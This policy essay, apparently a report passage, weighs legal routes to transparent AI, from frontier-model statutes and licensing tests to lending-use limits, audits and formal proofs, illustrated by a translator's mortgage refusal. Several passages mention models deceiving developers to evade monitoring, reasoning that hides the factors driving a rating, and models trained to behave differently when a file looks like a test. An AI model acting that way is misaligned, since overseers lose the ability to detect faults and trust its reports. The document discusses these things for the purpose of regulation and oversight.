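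Suppose the woman also missed two court dates because she was in hospital. With the points table, her lawyer can show how many points those dates added and ask the judge to disregard them. With the network, her lawyer could ask the court to run it again without the missed dates. That would help, but the lawyer couldn't argue that the network treats missed dates unreasonably, because nobody could say how it treats them. If due process gives defendants a right to make that objection, an audit showing equal error rates for every racial group wouldn't satisfy that right.

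## Could any mandate reach frontier systems?

Frontier systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and nobody can follow how any of them computes an answer. A law requiring them to be transparent by construction would therefore forbid them all. The frontier laws in California, New York and the European Union regulate what developers test, publish and report, but do not restrict how the models are designed. A legislature has a better chance of controlling how other organisations use frontier models, for example by limiting which decisions a bank may leave to them.

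### What frontier law requires now

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which are risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days.

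The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires companies to be transparent, but it has no rule on their models' architecture, interpretability or readable reasoning. A California State Assembly analysis called it a "very light-touch approach".

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 with almost the same duties and a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so filing it is not like getting a licence. New York has no rule on architecture, interpretability or readable reasoning either.

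Both laws define a critical safety incident to include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A developer that could read its model's reasoning would be more likely to notice such deception. Neither law requires developers to have this ability, so they could miss the deception and never report it.

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. They must document a model's architecture and number of parameters, but they may choose any architecture. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents. A voluntary code of practice gives examples of measures a developer might use, including methods for making a model's written reasoning more transparent, but a company can follow the code without adopting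 them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

| Bill | Who would test the models | What else it would do |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Independent organisations | Set no binding federal safety standards |
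| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Require approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Set safety standards, allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for unintended actions that harm others |

None of these provisions concerns a model's structure. The SAFE draft comes closest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing agency, require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". An official might argue that people can't oversee a model whose reasoning they can't read, but a developer would reply that testing and monitoring are oversight too.

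Campaigners for stricter rules haven't made architecture a priority. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that their minimum was binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Because the ban is based on what a system can do, it would presumably cover a transparent superintelligence too.

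### A translator's mortgage

Suppose a bank receives mortgage applications with 60 pages of statements, tax returns and letters. A frontier model reads each file and fills in three factors. A published points table then decides, and the bank refuses anyone who loses more than 60 points. A self-employed translator gets this result:

| Factor | Value the model gave | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments in the past year | 1 | 20 |
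| Months when income was below the mortgage payment | 2 | 10 |
| Stability of income, from 0 to 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Total | | 66 |

She can check the first two values against her bank statements, but not the 4. With a 5, she would have lost only 30 points and got the loan. The table is transparent by construction, but the decision depends on a number from a black box. A legislature could try to deal with this in five ways.

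### Forbidding opaque models at the training stage

An outright mandate that models be trained to be transparent would ban every frontier system now on sale. No developer could replace them with equally capable readable models, because the most readable language models so far need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones.

If the mandate borrowed California's threshold of 10²⁶ training operations, it could also encourage developers to build opaque models just below it. If readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as equally capable opaque ones, an opaque model trained with just under 10²⁶ operations would match a readable one trained with 10²⁸ to 10²⁹. That ratio comes from small models and may not hold for large ones.

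A regulator could easily find the developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs, and evaluators working inside them could see what they were training. Deciding whether a model counted as transparent by construction would be harder. If the regulator accepted a layer of named concepts like the one in Steerling-8B, developers could comply while leaving most of the calculation opaque. If the regulator rejected it, developers could train abroad, or train a smaller opaque model on a larger one's answers.

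The translator's bank would have to go back to employees or use a weaker model. An employee might also rate her income as 4 and not be able to explain why. But she could ask him, and he could look at the file again.

Opponents say AI changes too quickly for design rules. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification of AI, said that trying to write perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work" (quoted by Capitol Releases). Lawfare similarly argues that definitions may not fit future models. These objections are strong for frontier systems but weaker for credit scores, where points tables have changed little in decades.

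Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, propose an alternative that would reward safer designs without prescribing one. The government would set a maximum level of risk, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, and outside assessors would estimate each company's risk. Companies would then have a reason to agree among themselves to use safer algorithms, even ones ten times less efficient. If readable models were safer, developers might choose them to stay under the cap.

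The weakness of Lifland and colleagues' proposal is that it relies on a risk estimate. Nobody has a record of past catastrophes from which to calculate a 1% risk, so two competent assessors could give very different figures. Lifland and colleagues admit that the subjectivity of risk assessment makes their proposal more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

### A licence for readable reasoning

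Under a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act, a regulator could make readable reasoning a condition of approval. A weaker version of this requirement would ban latent reasoning. That ban would forbid little today, and it wouldn't make a model's written reasoning match what it computed.

A stronger mandate would test whether the model's stated reasoning mentions the factors that changed its rating. An inspector could prepare 1,000 pairs of loan files that are identical except for the applicant's postcode. Suppose the model gives different ratings in 200 pairs but mentions the postcode in its reasoning for only 50 of them. In the other 150, a reader could not tell from the reasoning that the postcode had changed the rating. The model would score 25%, and would fail if the licence required, say, 90%.

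A high threshold could exclude the newest models and allow older ones, because developers have found that some recent models' reasoning is less informative than their predecessors'. A developer could also raise its model's score by training it to mention postcodes whenever a file looked like a test, without making its reasoning more honest in general. To guard against this, the inspector would have to keep changing the test and keep its details secret.

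CAISI is the obvious agency to run such tests, but it would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that any check before release "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, also reported in August that only a select group of companies would see how the White House planned to vet new models, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a model had met the government's criteria.

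A licence that applied only to release would leave out models that a company keeps for its own use. The SAFE draft would cover these models by requiring tests before internal deployment too.

A stated reason might help the translator. If the model wrote that she had "no work booked beyond March", she could point to the signed contract on page 41 and ask for a new rating. The bank could add the contract to the file and run the model again to check whether it mattered. But if the rating had depended on her postcode instead, correcting the stated reason might not change the rating.

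### Limits on what the model may decide

A legislature could forbid lenders, courts or hospitals to base certain decisions solely on a general-purpose model, without regulating the model's developers. The GDPR's limits on automated decisions and the French and EU rulings on self-learning systems also restrict uses.

The ban would have little effect on lending at present, since banks generally don't let generative AI decide on loans. Existing bank supervisors, data protection authorities and courts could enforce it. They would need to understand only how a bank used the model, not the model itself.

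The word "sole" creates two easy ways around the rule. A bank could have an employee approve 200 of the model's decisions an hour without reading the files. It could also put a points table between the model and the decision, as the translator's bank did. That bank would say it refused her because of the points table, even though the model's stability rating accounted for 36 of her 66 points.

In Europe, the SCHUFA ruling should help her, because the bank draws strongly on the model's rating. A legislature could go further and apply the rule suggested earlier for computed inputs. A value from a general-purpose model could then count against an applicant only if a person could check it against the original file. The bank could keep the first two factors if it gave a page number for each. It would have to drop the stability rating or replace it with something an applicant can check, such as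 how many months of future work are already under contract.

Checking would matter even if the model rarely made mistakes. If it got 1% of values wrong, about 2,000 of every 100,000 two-factor files would contain an error. Applicants could use the page numbers to find those errors, though not all of them would check.

The rule might make the table less accurate, because the stability rating it removes may have helped to predict who would repay.

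Drafters should not tie the rule to the term "general-purpose". California defines a foundation model as one with broad training data, general output and many possible uses. A bank could take such a model, retrain it to read only loan files and argue that the definition no longer applied. A rule covering any computed value that people can't check would prevent that argument.

### Terms for public contracts

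Governments can also set conditions when they buy AI. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) recommended that federal agencies contract only with frontier language model developers who ensure that their systems are "objective" and free of ideological bias. This condition applies to a model's output, but an agency could also require readable reasoning or access for inspectors. The plan also called for an interpretability research programme led by DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency.

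Procurement terms would restrict only what the government buys. Contracting officers would enforce them, and a company that lost a contract could challenge the award if the winner didn't meet the terms. An agency that demanded full transparency by construction couldn't buy any frontier model. More realistically, it could require a supplier to keep the text of the model's reasoning, freeze the version in use and let outside experts examine it.

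Agencies might avoid their own transparency terms by granting waivers or by buying a large software package that contains a frontier model. A developer that earns most of its money from private customers could also refuse the contract. The terms would work better for narrow tools, such as pretrial risk scores, where a government is the main customer and can ask for a points table instead of an opaque model.

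The translator's bank is private, so procurement terms wouldn't apply to it. But if a public agency insured the mortgage, it could require checkable factors as a condition of the insurance.

### Measuring interpretability and publishing the result

The best-known case for learning to understand frontier models is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argued that people can't stop AI but can steer it, and that understanding how models work is a large part of steering. He wanted a routine examination, like an MRI scan, that would reveal deception or other faults before a model's release. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

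Amodei didn't want the law to mandate such scans yet, because the methods were so undeveloped that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He wanted companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they used interpretability to test models. He also wanted controls on chip exports to China, to give researchers more time before the most powerful systems arrived.

New York might be able to introduce a version of his disclosure rule without a new statute. The RAISE Act lets the new AI office consider extra reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could ask developers to publish measurements of how well they understand their models, although a company might argue that this goes beyond the Act. Once the Act takes effect in January, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a required document and up to $3 million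 for later ones.

The duty would forbid only false or missing reports, so its value would depend on what developers measured. They would naturally choose a flattering measurement, such as the share of a model's predictions that concepts explain, with unnamed concepts included in the count. Amodei's essay describes a more demanding exercise, in which one Anthropic team deliberately put a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

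An outside auditor could turn this into a comparable figure. She might hide 20 different faults in copies of a model and report that the developer's staff found 14, or 70%. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so this figure would not estimate the share of real faults the developer would catch. The developer could redact parts of its report to protect trade secrets or security, as both state laws allow, but the auditor would have seen the full result.

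The translator would gain little from this directly. Her bank might choose a model with a better score, but she would still have a stability rating of 4 and no explanation for it. The bank's supervisor might gain more, because New York put the AI office inside its Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. The same department could compare a developer's report with a lender's use of the model.

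Amodei now wants stronger laws, but still not an architecture mandate. In June 2026 he wrote that transparency laws and export controls "are not enough". Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he proposed mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, limits on AI improving itself, and control over the overall pace of development. He writes that the danger of losing control depends partly on "how well we can look inside" a model, but he doesn't list readable models among the five principles.

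Amodei's company, Anthropic, would have to obey any such law, so his proposals deserve some scepticism. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, criticises a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October for being much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act. But Amodei's 2025 objection to mandatory scans doesn't depend on his motives, because legislatures still have no agreed test for whether a company understands its model well enough.

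### Asking for proof instead

Another group of researchers would rather have a mathematical guarantee than a readable model. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a system with three parts:

- a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
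- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

People would check the proof and the assumptions behind it, while the AI could remain a black box. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that such proofs are the only way to control AI much more capable than people. A program that checks a proof can be short and simple, so people needn't trust or understand the system that found the proof. They also suggest using AI to extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which would be easier to verify. That code could come much closer to transparency by construction.

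Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof applies to symbols, not to the physical world. Suppose a proof shows that the chance of harm is at most *ε* if the world model is right, and the chance that the world model is wrong in some way that matters is *δ*. Then

chance of harm ≤ *ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is one in 100, the guarantee limits the risk only to about one in 100. Supporters reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, but someone still has to estimate that uncertainty correctly.

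AI systems have become much better at writing computer-checked proofs since these papers appeared, so the verifier is now a smaller obstacle. The other two parts remain difficult. A bank could prove that its points table never penalises an applicant for a higher stability rating, but not that a model had judged the translator's income correctly, because nobody has written a mathematical definition of a stable income that covers every letter from every client. In a law on frontier systems, proof would therefore be more useful for showing that an AI agent stays within narrow limits, such as which files it may open, than for showing that its judgement is sound in general.

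### Foreign developers and downloadable models

A rule on training or release mainly binds developers against whom the government can enforce it. The RAISE Act covers frontier models operating even partly in New York, wherever their developers are based. But New York would struggle to collect a penalty from a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

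Downloadable models also give users a way around a ban. If Congress forbade American developers to train opaque models, the translator's bank could download a foreign one instead. The closer that model came to the best closed models in ability, the less the ban would change.

Amodei opposes a halt to AI development partly because he thinks democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. An outright mandate applied at training would have a similar effect, since American developers would have to return to much weaker models. Lifland and colleagues answer that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal. That argument is reasonable for a temporary slowdown but much weaker for a permanent design rule, because Chinese developers could eventually catch up and would have no duty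 to stop there.

Rules on how models are used mostly avoid this problem. A supervisor can require checkable factors whether the bank's model comes from California or Beijing. A downloadable model may even be easier to supervise, because the bank can keep an unchanged copy and rerun the translator's file a year later. With a closed model, the bank depends on the developer to keep the old version available.

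A licensing law would need a similar rule for users. Without one, a bank could switch to an unlicensed model as soon as the regulator refused a licence. Supervisors could forbid the firms they regulate to run unlicensed models, and check compliance by comparing models' digital fingerprints. That would cover banks, insurers and hospitals, but would do almost nothing to stop someone from running a downloaded model on private hardware.
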